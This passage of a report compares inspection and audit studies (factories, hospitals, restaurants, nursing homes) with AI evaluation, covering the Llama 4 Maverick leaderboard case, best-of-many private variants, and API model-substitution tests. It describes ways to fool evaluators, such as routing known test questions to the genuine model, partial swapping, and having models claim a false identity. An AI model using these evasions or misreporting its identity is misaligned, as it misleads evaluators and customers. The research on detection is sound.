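These errors can arise without any agency demanding good news. In their *Introduction* to impact evaluation in aid agencies, White and Bamberger (2008) report that in their experience pressure for a positive spin is rare, and some agencies encourage criticism. They concede that their evidence is anecdotal, say the critics' is too, and know of no systematic analysis. *Things you Wanted to Know about Bias in Evaluations* (2014) puts more weight on the incentives of policymakers and evaluators, and recommends that independent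 researchers repeat studies and revisit sites. The remedy depends on which view is right, because a longer deadline would help an evaluator who couldn't reach the dropouts but wouldn't help if the client didn't want to hear from them.

### Interviews arranged by a manager

A host who arranges interviews can influence who answers and what they say. The best evidence comes from factories, where clothing and toy brands pay auditors to check how their suppliers treat workers.

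The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) carried out more than 6,000 such audits in 1999. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, O'Rourke (2000) describes going with its auditors to garment factories in Shanghai and Seoul. The auditors asked managers to help choose the workers to interview, collect their personnel files and bring them in. The managers therefore knew who was speaking, for how long and about what. In Shanghai, the interviews took place in a manager's office and lasted seven to ten minutes, and the auditor read out the questions without looking up. In Seoul, they were held in a hallway just outside the manager's office.

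Randy Rankin, who led this work at PwC, told The Harvard Crimson (2000) that its teams interviewed randomly selected workers in confidence and in their own language. He also complained that O'Rourke had generalised from two visits to 6,000. Their accounts of selection may be closer than they sound, since O'Rourke also writes that workers were chosen "at random", though he puts the phrase in quotation marks. But random selection would not have made the answers candid, because a worker whom the manager has just fetched knows that he can trace a complaint to her. Staff at an AI company may have similar worries about interviews their employer arranges.

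O'Rourke lists serious problems that the auditors missed. Workers in Seoul used benzene, which causes cancer, to clean spots off clothes, and the factory neither recorded nor paid overtime. In Shanghai, management ran the union. CorpWatch's *Report Says Global Accounting Firm Overlooks Factory Abuses* adds that PwC put the working week in Shanghai at 50 to 60 hours, while O'Rourke found that one employee's time card showed 316.5 hours in a month, or about 75 a week, with 20 days worked in a row. Rankin disputed the alleged violations, citing local law.

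Some of the failures were poor auditing that better interviews would not have fixed. The auditors could have read the time card, and a trained inspector could have recognised a dangerous solvent. The auditor in Seoul skipped every question about freedom of association and said this was because the factory had no union. These failures happened even though PwC knew months in advance that O'Rourke would be watching.

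Intimidation does more damage if the auditor also demands strong proof from workers, because frightened workers can then appear satisfied. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* describes how the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body, expected workers to prove violations beyond a shadow of doubt. An expert had noted that managers were often nearby during worker interviews.

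*Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2007) used interviews held outside the factory. Three Swedish toy retailers gave Egels-Zandén lists of Chinese suppliers that they considered among their best at following their codes of conduct, and he chose three from each list. In spring 2004, two former factory workers who were working with a Hong Kong labour group approached employees outside the nine factories at lunch and dinner time. They promised anonymity and interviewed 108 people for about 20 minutes each.

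All nine suppliers broke some of the nine standards Egels-Zandén checked, and more than two-thirds failed most of them. SwedWatch and Fair Trade Center's *Easy to manage*, based on the same round of interviews, reports that 14-hour days, seven days a week, were not unusual in the peak season. That is 98 hours a week, when the codes and Chinese law allowed 40, plus at most 36 hours of overtime a month. Egels-Zandén concludes that the suppliers had mainly succeeded in deceiving inspectors, by keeping what inspectors saw separate from how the factory actually ran.

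This bad result is more persuasive because the retailers chose the suppliers. If the suppliers that a retailer considers its best are breaking the code, the others probably are too. If all nine had passed, the study would have provided little evidence about the rest.

The method has its own selection problems. About half of the people the interviewers approached refused to talk, although they did not differ visibly from those who agreed in age, sex, department or place of origin. The interviewers belonged to a campaigning organisation and might have encouraged the answers it wanted. Egels-Zandén counted a supplier as breaking a standard if at least two employees described a breach and no other employee gave evidence of compliance. A breach in one department was enough. The interviews are good evidence that breaches occurred, but weak evidence of how many workers they affected, because there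 were only 10 to 15 interviews at factories that employed up to 8,000 people.

Egels-Zandén returned to four of the suppliers in 2009 with a similar method and found substantial improvements (*Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*, 2014). This makes it less likely that the method finds abuse regardless of the facts.

### How large the errors are

Field studies are much better at explaining how these errors arise than at measuring them. Leonard's count shows how unevenly the advisers in Kenya spread their visits, but not how wrong they were about the area as a result. Many of the other examples are stories. Chambers warns that people remember and repeat good stories, which leads to exaggeration, and a dull visit that gave a fair picture is unlikely to be retold.

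The toy study cannot isolate the effect of moving interviews off site. Compared with an ordinary audit, it also changed the interviewers, the notice given and the promise of anonymity, and nobody interviewed the same workers inside the factory for comparison. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* contrasts what auditors wrote about a Thai case with what workers told journalists. Because it draws on cases that someone had already investigated independently, it can show how badly audits fail but not how often. To measure the error, researchers need a second sample that the host did not choose, or an experiment that varies only one condition, such as advance notice.

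### Remedies and their costs

Chambers proposed simple remedies in 1980. Visitors can walk away from the road, look at places near the project as well as the project, and make unscheduled stops. They can visit the sick at home, ask who has left or died, and come during the rains, or at least ask what the rains are like. Staying overnight helps because people talk more freely after dark. He admits that all this may be obvious, even banal, and that people, himself included, often ignore it.

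Chambers admires how Anil Shah, an Indian official, chose sites. Shah would pick a hard-to-reach village on the map and turn up unannounced, and what he found often embarrassed the local staff. In *Debiasing*, Chambers (2018) turns this into a routine. The visitor sets aside a day, hires an unmarked car and takes no officials. She drives 15 to 20 kilometres out of town, turns off for another 5 to 10, turns again and stops anywhere.

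He tried this in parts of India that had been declared free of open defecation, and says that all but one of the places he describes were very far from it. In one village, 35 toilets from an earlier programme no longer worked, and the 175 households had about 14 septic tanks between them. The people he spoke to had barely heard of the national toilet campaign, which was almost four years old. One such village is enough to disprove a claim that a whole district has succeeded. But readers cannot estimate from these places what share of villages the campaign had missed, because they are not a random sample. All were within a day's drive of a town, and he presumably wrote up the most striking.

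Finding people who dropped out or never joined takes longer, because they are seldom on anyone's list. In Tanzania in 2002, the Swiss development agency had its staff and partners each spend two separate days living and working with very poor families, without notebooks. One participant found a family farming with a single broken hoe. The staff learned that they had underestimated how much poor people cared about housing. The UN refugee agency introduced an annual week of such meetings. Chambers reports that an evaluation found them extremely useful, though they added to the workload and few senior managers took part.

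O'Rourke recommends interviewing workers privately, at home or in local gathering places, or through organisations they trust, such as unions and church groups. He also suggests telephone hotlines, and giving workers time to collect pay slips that an auditor can compare with the company's figures. The toy study shows some of the difficulties. Half the workers refused, those who agreed resisted being recorded, and the researcher depended on a campaigning group because foreigners would have had trouble doing the interviews. Trusted organisations can also be gatekeepers. For example, a union may introduce an auditor mostly to people with grievances.

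Refusing every arrangement would also lose information. Hosts know about work that an outsider has never heard of, and Chambers warns that a visitor who specifies too exactly what she wants to see may discourage them from showing it. He also considers it unethical to skip a community that has prepared for a visit unless there is a compelling reason. Some people can be reached only by arrangement. Rural women in South Asia, for example, often find it most convenient to meet after dark, when their work is done, so a visitor who stops at random in the afternoon will miss them.

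He usually advises visitors to avoid formal lunches because they take time from seeing and listening. Near Kabul in 2006, however, one of the very few women he managed to speak to in three days was a community organiser who joined his party for lunch behind a curtain. In another community nearby, he met some of the poorer people in a spare hour after the official meeting. He recommends accepting the visit the host proposes and asking for unscheduled time elsewhere.

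## Experiments: does advance notice or choice of auditor change the result?

Researchers in Denmark tested the effect of advance notice on its own in a trial covering most of the country's public hospitals. They expected surprise visits to reveal about twice as many faults as announced visits, but found no clear difference.

### The Danish hospital trial

In 2014, trained surveyors regularly checked Danish public hospitals against national standards for accreditation. Critics said that announcing the survey dates let hospitals present an "arranged reality". In a trial that began that year, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, 2017) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones, to help the national accreditation institute decide whether to stop announcing the dates.

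All 23 hospitals received a date for a meeting between their managers and the surveyors, and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. It did at 11 hospitals, but the surveyors arrived about three months early at the other 12. According to the trial's plan, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), the 11 announced hospitals also got a reminder a week ahead so that they could find staff to help the surveyors.

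Teams of one doctor and one nurse, both from other regions, rated wards on 113 indicators, such as how staff identified patients and gave out medicines. They made 16,202 ratings, about 700 per hospital. They found some fault in 4.0% of ratings at the unannounced hospitals and 3.5% at the announced ones. After adjustment, the rate was 0.6 percentage points higher without notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. There was no clear difference either on six safety standards that hospitals could lose full accreditation for failing.

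The researchers had planned for fault rates of 10% without notice and 5% with it, and calculated a 98% chance of detecting that gap. They assumed that ratings from the same hospital would be almost independent, with a correlation of 0.01, but it was 0.11. Ratings that resemble each other add less information, so the real chance was lower than 98%. The confidence interval still makes a five-point gap unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a gap of one or two points, which would be large compared with a fault rate of 3.5%. Even the measured gap of 0.6 points, if real, means that surprise visits found about a sixth more faults.

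The announced hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the institute had agreed to keep the results private and not to let them affect accreditation. Many Danish doctors already resented survey paperwork, so managers may have decided to let the surveyors see an ordinary day. In that case both groups behaved as if they had no notice, and the trial could not have found an effect. Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm that this happened, and they think it would have required an agreement among all the hospitals in a region.

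The trial also had a selection problem. Seven of the 30 invited hospitals (23%) declined, all from the 20 that were free to refuse. The other ten were due for an official inspection and took the trial visit in its place. Ehlers and colleagues see no reason to think the seven were worse hospitals, because their next full accreditation survey was due just after the trial, which would explain why they didn't want another one. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the hospitals that took part, but it cannot show how the other seven would have responded to notice.

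### Nursing homes and short notice

Dutch inspectors visited the same nursing homes twice, first unannounced and later by appointment. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, conclude that the unannounced visits did not reveal more or different risks, but gave a better view of the care residents received. They consider announced visits the best way to assess how a home is organised and whether it has what it needs to provide good care.

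The unannounced visit came first, which makes the result on risks more surprising. Each home could have corrected its faults before the announced visit, and that should have made the unannounced visit appear better at finding risks even if notice had no effect. But Klerks and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily.

Few other researchers have tested notice in health care. Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues (2017), in *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, searched for studies of hospital accreditation and found only four that qualified, two of which were the Danish trial and its plan. Another was a 2012 Australian trial by Greenfield and colleagues, in which 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices had two days' notice of a visit. Surveyors judged them more harshly than at the previous, fully announced survey, especially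 on clinical care as opposed to administration. The comparison is weak because the two surveys were done at different times and the short-notice one covered only some of the standards. After a further trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

### Restaurants that can see the inspector coming

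Health inspectors in Los Angeles County do not announce their visits to restaurants. But many restaurants share a building, such as a hotel or a food court, and an inspector may visit several of them on the same day, so those visited later can get advance notice. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) uses 9,545 inspections of 1,913 food businesses to compare each business's results on different days. Inspectors recorded 7.75% more violations, and 16.27% more major critical violations (the most serious kind), when a business was the only one inspected in its building that day than when its neighbours were inspected too.

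These percentages correspond to fairly small numbers of violations. A business averaged about 3.6 violations on days with several inspections, so the increase is about 0.28 per inspection. For major critical violations, it is about one more in every 36 inspections. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first business inspected on a day with several inspections has no warning, and the Los Angeles data do not show which business that was.

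Las Vegas records when each restaurant inspection starts. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used these times to compare visits when 1,312 restaurants were inspected first in their building with visits when the same restaurants were inspected later and had an average of 84 minutes' warning. When inspected first, they received 21% more demerits (penalty points) and 31% more citations for critical violations.

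Across all 8,375 inspections, restaurants inspected first had 46% more demerits than those inspected later, but this simple comparison exaggerates the effect of inspection order. More than half of the gap disappears when each restaurant is compared only with itself, because the restaurants that tended to be inspected first also tended to have more violations.

Makofske also checked which kinds of violation the warning affected. Some are behaviours that a manager can correct with a quick reminder, such as staff not washing their hands. Restaurants had 26% more of these when they were inspected first. The increase was 18% when the count also included problems that staff can fix quickly by cleaning or moving food. Violations that nobody can fix in an afternoon, such as bad plumbing or a pest infestation, rose by only 5%, an effect close to zero.

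This pattern is hard to explain if inspectors went first to the restaurants they suspected, since they would presumably have found bad plumbing there as well. Tired inspectors might also miss things later in the day, but the result held when Makofske included later inspections in a building only if they began within the first hour of the inspector's shift. Nobody assigned the order at random, so some doubt remains, though less than in most studies of this kind.

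### Nursing homes that can guess the date

Even unannounced inspections can be predictable. US nursing homes must have an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, and about three-quarters of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. A manager therefore knows that an inspector is very unlikely to come in week 25 and quite likely around week 50.

In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used daily payroll records and patient assessments to measure how hard nursing homes were working in each week of this cycle. Their index of effort combines measures such as nursing hours per resident and the share of residents not receiving antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. Effort stayed above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected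 its faults. It then stayed flat until the next inspection became likely, when it rose again. It rose sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles.

Patient survival followed the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4% fewer deaths, though the usual change over a cycle was much smaller. They found no sign that homes were admitting healthier patients when survival was higher.

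They then built a model of how homes would respond to other timetables. It suggests that the current threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the dates unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save 10% more lives, because homes respond more to a steady moderate risk than to a high risk concentrated in a few weeks. However, inspectors would sometimes go a long time without visiting a home, and regulators would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. These figures come from a simulation, and no regulator has tested them.

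Nursing homes also react once inspectors arrive. Chen and Dillender (2025) found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that on the busiest day of an inspection, the average home used about 10 more hours of nurses' time and 7 more of nursing assistants' time than usual. Admissions fell by 9%. Homes also sent more patients to hospital, which left fewer residents for staff to look after, and took them back within two weeks. Nearly all of these changes disappeared the day after the inspection ended.

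An inspector who sees those extra staff will think the home is better staffed than it usually is. But she may still tell good homes from bad ones. Chen and Dillender compared patients living closer to a home with an above-median inspection rating with patients living closer to one rated below the median. Since distance affects where people go but probably not how ill they are, this helps separate the quality of the home from the health of its patients. They estimate that going to a higher-rated home lowers the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%.

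The ranking can still be correct because most homes improve for the inspection. If two homes with 20 and 30 staff each bring in five more, the inspector sees 25 and 35, so both counts are too high but their order is correct. The ranking fails if the worse home temporarily improves much more than the better one. Chen and Dillender found larger increases in staff hours at homes with poor past ratings, and ratings predicted deaths less well among homes that reacted strongly to inspections.

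### Hospitals behave differently while inspectors are present

An unannounced visit is secret only until it begins. Unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals last several days, and everyone knows about them by the first afternoon. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted in the week of a survey with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The sample covered 1,984 hospitals, with about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks and 1.46 million in the other weeks.

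Healthcare Dive reports 30-day death rates of 7.03% for patients in survey weeks and 7.21% in other weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. The adjusted difference there was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small. The number and type of patients hardly changed.

The fall in deaths did not seem to come from the things that surveyors check, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* (Harvard Medical School) that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were more careful because someone was watching.

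Barnett and colleagues' study suggests that an unannounced inspection may not show ordinary practice either, but it did not compare announced surveys with unannounced ones, so it is not direct evidence about the effect of notice. If staff become more careful when inspectors arrive, inspectors in both arms of the Danish trial may have seen better care than patients usually got, which would have narrowed the difference between the arms.

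### Choosing and paying the auditor

These studies all changed what the inspected organisation knew, whereas Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the position of the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was usually higher.

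For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other people to repeat some measurements, so an auditor who invented a number risked being caught. These auditors reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass plants that exceeded the pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because it had become harder to buy a favorable report.

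This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt their reports. But the auditors could already reach the chimneys, and the experiment did not give them better access. Random assignment removes the auditor's motive to lie without correcting a misleading sample. Suppose the limit is 150 units and a chimney normally emits 180. An auditor who wants to keep the plant's business reports 145, while one who is paid from a central fund and knows the measurement may be repeated reports 180. If the plant turns off a furnace for the visit, both auditors will measure 140 and report it honestly.

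The researchers also changed several things at once, so the main comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. In another experiment, run over roughly the same years and published in 2018, the same four economists increased how often regulators inspected Indian factories. Makofske reports that the regulators cited those factories for more violations of emissions standards. More inspections give a plant more chances of being caught on an ordinary day, so this result is more relevant to the question of access.

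A central body that assigned and paid AI evaluators would likewise make them less dependent on developers, but it would not give them a more representative version of the system to test.

### When notice matters

The results may be mixed because notice matters when an organisation can change its conduct quickly and then change it back, but matters less when the inspection measures something durable, such as a building or a written policy. The Las Vegas study is the best evidence for this, because it tested both kinds of violation in the same restaurants. The extra shifts in US nursing homes also fit this explanation, since they disappeared a day after the inspectors left. The Australian trial fits too, because short notice made more difference to clinical care than to administration.

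The Dutch study only partly fits the idea that advance notice lets a home hide bad conduct. Surprise visits gave a better view of care, which staff can change quickly, and announced visits were good enough for judging organisation, which takes longer to change. But if notice lets homes hide bad conduct, surprise visits should also have found more risks, and they did not.

The Danish trial does not fit. Of its 113 indicators, 102 measured whether staff followed the hospital's guidelines in practice, and only four concerned the guidelines themselves. Hospitals could have improved much of what these indicators measured for two days if they had wanted to.

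Motive probably explains more of the Danish result. A Las Vegas restaurant must display its grade at the entrance, and too many demerits can close it. A US nursing home's inspection affects its public rating and can threaten its government funding. The Danish hospitals had nothing comparable at stake in the trial.

| What inspectors measured | Could it change in time? | Was there a strong reason to change it? | What happened |
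|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly fixed violations, Las Vegas restaurants | Yes, within hours | Yes | 18–26% more violations without warning |
| Plumbing, equipment and pests, Las Vegas restaurants | No | Yes | About 5% more without warning, close to zero |
| Staffing, US nursing homes | Yes, within a day | Yes | Extra shifts during the inspection, gone the next day |
| Mostly clinical practice, Danish hospitals | Probably | No | No clear difference |

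The two results may also disagree less than they appear to. If notice had hidden the same share of faults in Denmark as it hid demerits in Las Vegas, the fault rate would have been about 0.7 points higher without notice. That is close to the 0.6-point difference Ehlers and colleagues measured, which they could not distinguish from chance. So the Danish trial is good evidence against the large effect its designers expected, but weak evidence against an effect like the one in restaurants. A trial in which inspection results were published and had real consequences would test the explanation better.

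### What would have to be true of AI

None of these studies involved AI. For their results to apply, a developer would have to know when it is being evaluated, be able to change what the evaluator measures, and have a reason to do so.

The first condition usually holds when the developer controls access. A restaurant has to notice the inspector in the building, but a developer that gives an evaluator her own account knows which requests are hers, so keeping the date secret does not help much. A surprise evaluation would require access that the developer cannot link to her.

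If outside evaluators always test a model just before its release, the developer knows when scrutiny will begin and end. This timing is even more predictable than the nursing home schedule. Running some tests on random dates after release would remove the predictable period without scrutiny, but would sometimes leave a version untested for longer.

A developer can also quickly edit a deployed model's instructions, tighten a filter, or allow more computing time for each answer, then undo these changes when the evaluation ends. These settings are like handwashing in a kitchen, while the model's weights are more like the plumbing, since retraining takes time. Unlike a restaurant, though, a developer may have a replacement ready, because it can direct the evaluator's requests to another saved checkpoint. The evaluator can therefore rely on the weights staying the same only if she holds a copy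 or can verify that customers are using the same weights she is.

AI could be worse than any of the cases above in one respect, because a developer could change only what the evaluator's account receives. Customers would gain nothing and would have no change to notice. By contrast, when a kitchen cleans up for an inspector, that day's customers get cleaner food, and nursing home residents benefit from extra staff while the staff are there.

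The developer's motive is the least certain part. A company that asks for private testing to find faults before release is in a similar position to the Danish hospitals, and would mostly be deceiving itself by arranging a good result. It has more to gain from arranging one if the findings will be published on launch day or will determine whether it can release the model. But swapping versions leaves records, and employees who know about it may talk, so many developers might reasonably decide that a bad score is less dangerous than being caught.

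But the settings can differ without any such decision. An engineer might give the evaluator a faster connection or turn off a feature that isn't ready, and the evaluator would then test a version that customers don't use. The restaurant figures can't be used to estimate the resulting error, because its size depends on which setting changed and on the test. Measuring it requires running the same test on both the evaluator's version and the customers' version.

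## Comparisons of versions: is the evaluated AI the one people use?

In April 2025, the version of a model that Meta submitted to a public test came second, while the version it released to the public came 32nd on the same test.

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site turns these votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

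Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, with a score of 1,417 on LMArena. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement did say the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people found Maverick drastically different on LMArena from how it behaved elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) that Meta recommended.

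LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the submitted version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). That version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting. LMArena also tested the released version, which was in 32nd place on April 12.

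Maverick's drop of 30 places probably makes the difference in quality look larger than it was. The Decoder notes that the gaps between scores were often marginal and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. But people who chose Maverick because of its score were downloading a different version from the one that received it.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, said that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, an unofficial copy of a report in The Verge).

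Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on services that had not finished setting up the new models. Unfinished setup could explain why the released version behaved differently across services, but not the gap on LMArena, which ranked a different model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

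### The best of 27 variants

Companies tested private variants of their models on LMArena under anonymous names, and LMArena published scores only for models that became public. A company could therefore test many variants, release the one with the highest score, and leave the other scores unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in the months before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

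This is the best-of-many selection that Di Tillio and colleagues modelled, except that readers didn't know how many variants there were. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, each with a true score of 1,300. Their measured scores will vary, because each depends on which voters and requests the variant was tested with. If this noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, any one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring 1,320 or more, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will.

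On average, the best of the 27 will score about two standard deviations above its true level, which is 20 points here. Most of this overestimate comes from the first few variants. The best of two would score 5.6 points too high, the best of ten 15.4, and the best of 50 only 22.5.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the scores' confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and if they are 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from this noise.

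They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Noise alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so LMArena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant.

How much companies gain in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulations: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants were equally good, that gain would imply noise with a standard deviation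 of about five points. The larger estimates are plausible only if the variants really differ in how much voters like them.

LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new votes come in. This is true of bias due to luck. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes would reduce the error to about 5.5 points, though the company would already have had its launch-day publicity. New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the variant whose style suits the voters. LMArena considers such selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other purposes.

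In an early reply, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison was disappointed, because companies could still pick the best of dozens of variants and quietly retract the rest. LMArena also says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that testing was open to every company. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed LMArena was showing its model to too few voters.

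Private variants can also help a company train for the test, because each one collects more requests from LMArena's visitors. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weaker evidence of how human voters would respond.

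### Leaderboard rules in 2026

Arena now has a rule against what happened with Maverick. Its rules as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score at launch for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

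Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the company. If a model was first tested in private, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, but the rules include neither.

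Even if two models are identical, as promised, they can be run differently. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed a company to choose a system prompt for its public model. Arena has since removed the sentence that allowed this, but that doesn't prove the practice has ended. A model can also qualify for the leaderboard by being available as downloadable weights, through an API or in an app, and its answers may differ between them.

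The leaderboard now separates some of these settings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, such as "high" and "max", and labels some entries that use a particular harness (the software that runs a model through a task). In July 2026, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards, but the changelog gives no reason for this. In August, Arena replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image models with scores from the models' native endpoints, because the earlier scores came from fal.ai, an outside host.

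### Testing which model an API serves

A customer who pays for a named model through an API sees only the text it returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether that text comes from the model she paid for.

The auditor first needs a reference copy she trusts. Gao and colleagues used Llama weights that Meta had published. They took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and had both the reference copy and the API continue each one ten times. They needed more than one answer per prompt because models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models usually give different answers.

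Next, the auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. She averages these counts for pairs from the reference copy (R), pairs from the API (A), and mixed pairs with one answer from each (M). The test measures the distance between the two sources:

distance = R + A − 2M

If both sources run the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal, and the distance should be close to zero. If instead pairs from the same source match at 120 positions on average and mixed pairs match at 110, the distance is 120 + 120 − (2 × 110), or 20.

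Chance alone can produce a distance above zero. To see how large a distance chance produces, the auditor can draw two samples from her own copy and measure the distance between them, then repeat this 1,000 times. If the API's distance is larger than 99% of these, she concludes that the API is serving something different. Gao and colleagues ran this test ten times for each endpoint (one model offered by one company) and counted the endpoint as failing if at least half of the tests found a difference. To fail, an endpoint had to differ from the model at both of two common levels of numerical precision.

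In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies, and 11 failed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each of Fireworks's and Replicate's. All the endpoints run by Azure, Anyscale, Deepinfra and Together passed. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Liang co-founded Together, and the researchers say they didn't share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

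A company can fail the test without having swapped the model. It may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save money (quantization), added a hidden watermark to the text, or made a mistake in the settings. The difference can still be large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. But this distance is only a rough guide to quality. On a coding benchmark, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much endpoints differed in accuracy.

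### How a provider could pass the test

The test is weaker against a provider that swaps models only some of the time. If a substitute produces a fraction ρ of the answers, the distance is ρ² times what it would be if the substitute produced all of them. Swapping one answer in ten therefore reduces the distance to a hundredth of its full value, which is easy to mistake for noise.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this trick and several others. A provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, while giving ordinary customers the cheap one. A provider could also make substitution harder to detect by no longer releasing the probabilities a model assigns to its words. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave customers the probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each word or word fragment, and Anthropic's gave none.

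Some simple checks work poorly even when the provider does not try to evade them. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their quantized versions, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model to identify itself is not much help either. Models usually named their family and developer correctly, but gave the right technical details less than 5% of the time. Instructing models to claim to be Meta's Llama defeated this check for most of them, though some occasionally contradicted the claim.

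Several tests from 2026 are designed to handle both partial substitution and providers' legitimate changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A change in settings or in the system prompt shifts the whole batch of answers, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stand out. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, rival tests that tolerated the same legitimate settings had no power to detect it. *API-TAIL* requires the auditor to calculate the advertised model's probabilities, so it suits models with downloadable weights.

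*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) is about relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. It compares a relay's answers with those of a trusted endpoint, then tries to identify any substitute model and estimate its share of the traffic. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights but does have to trust the endpoint used for comparison. Cryptographic proofs or secure hardware could in principle remove the need for that trust, if the provider agreed to use them.

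### Resellers, developers and silent updates

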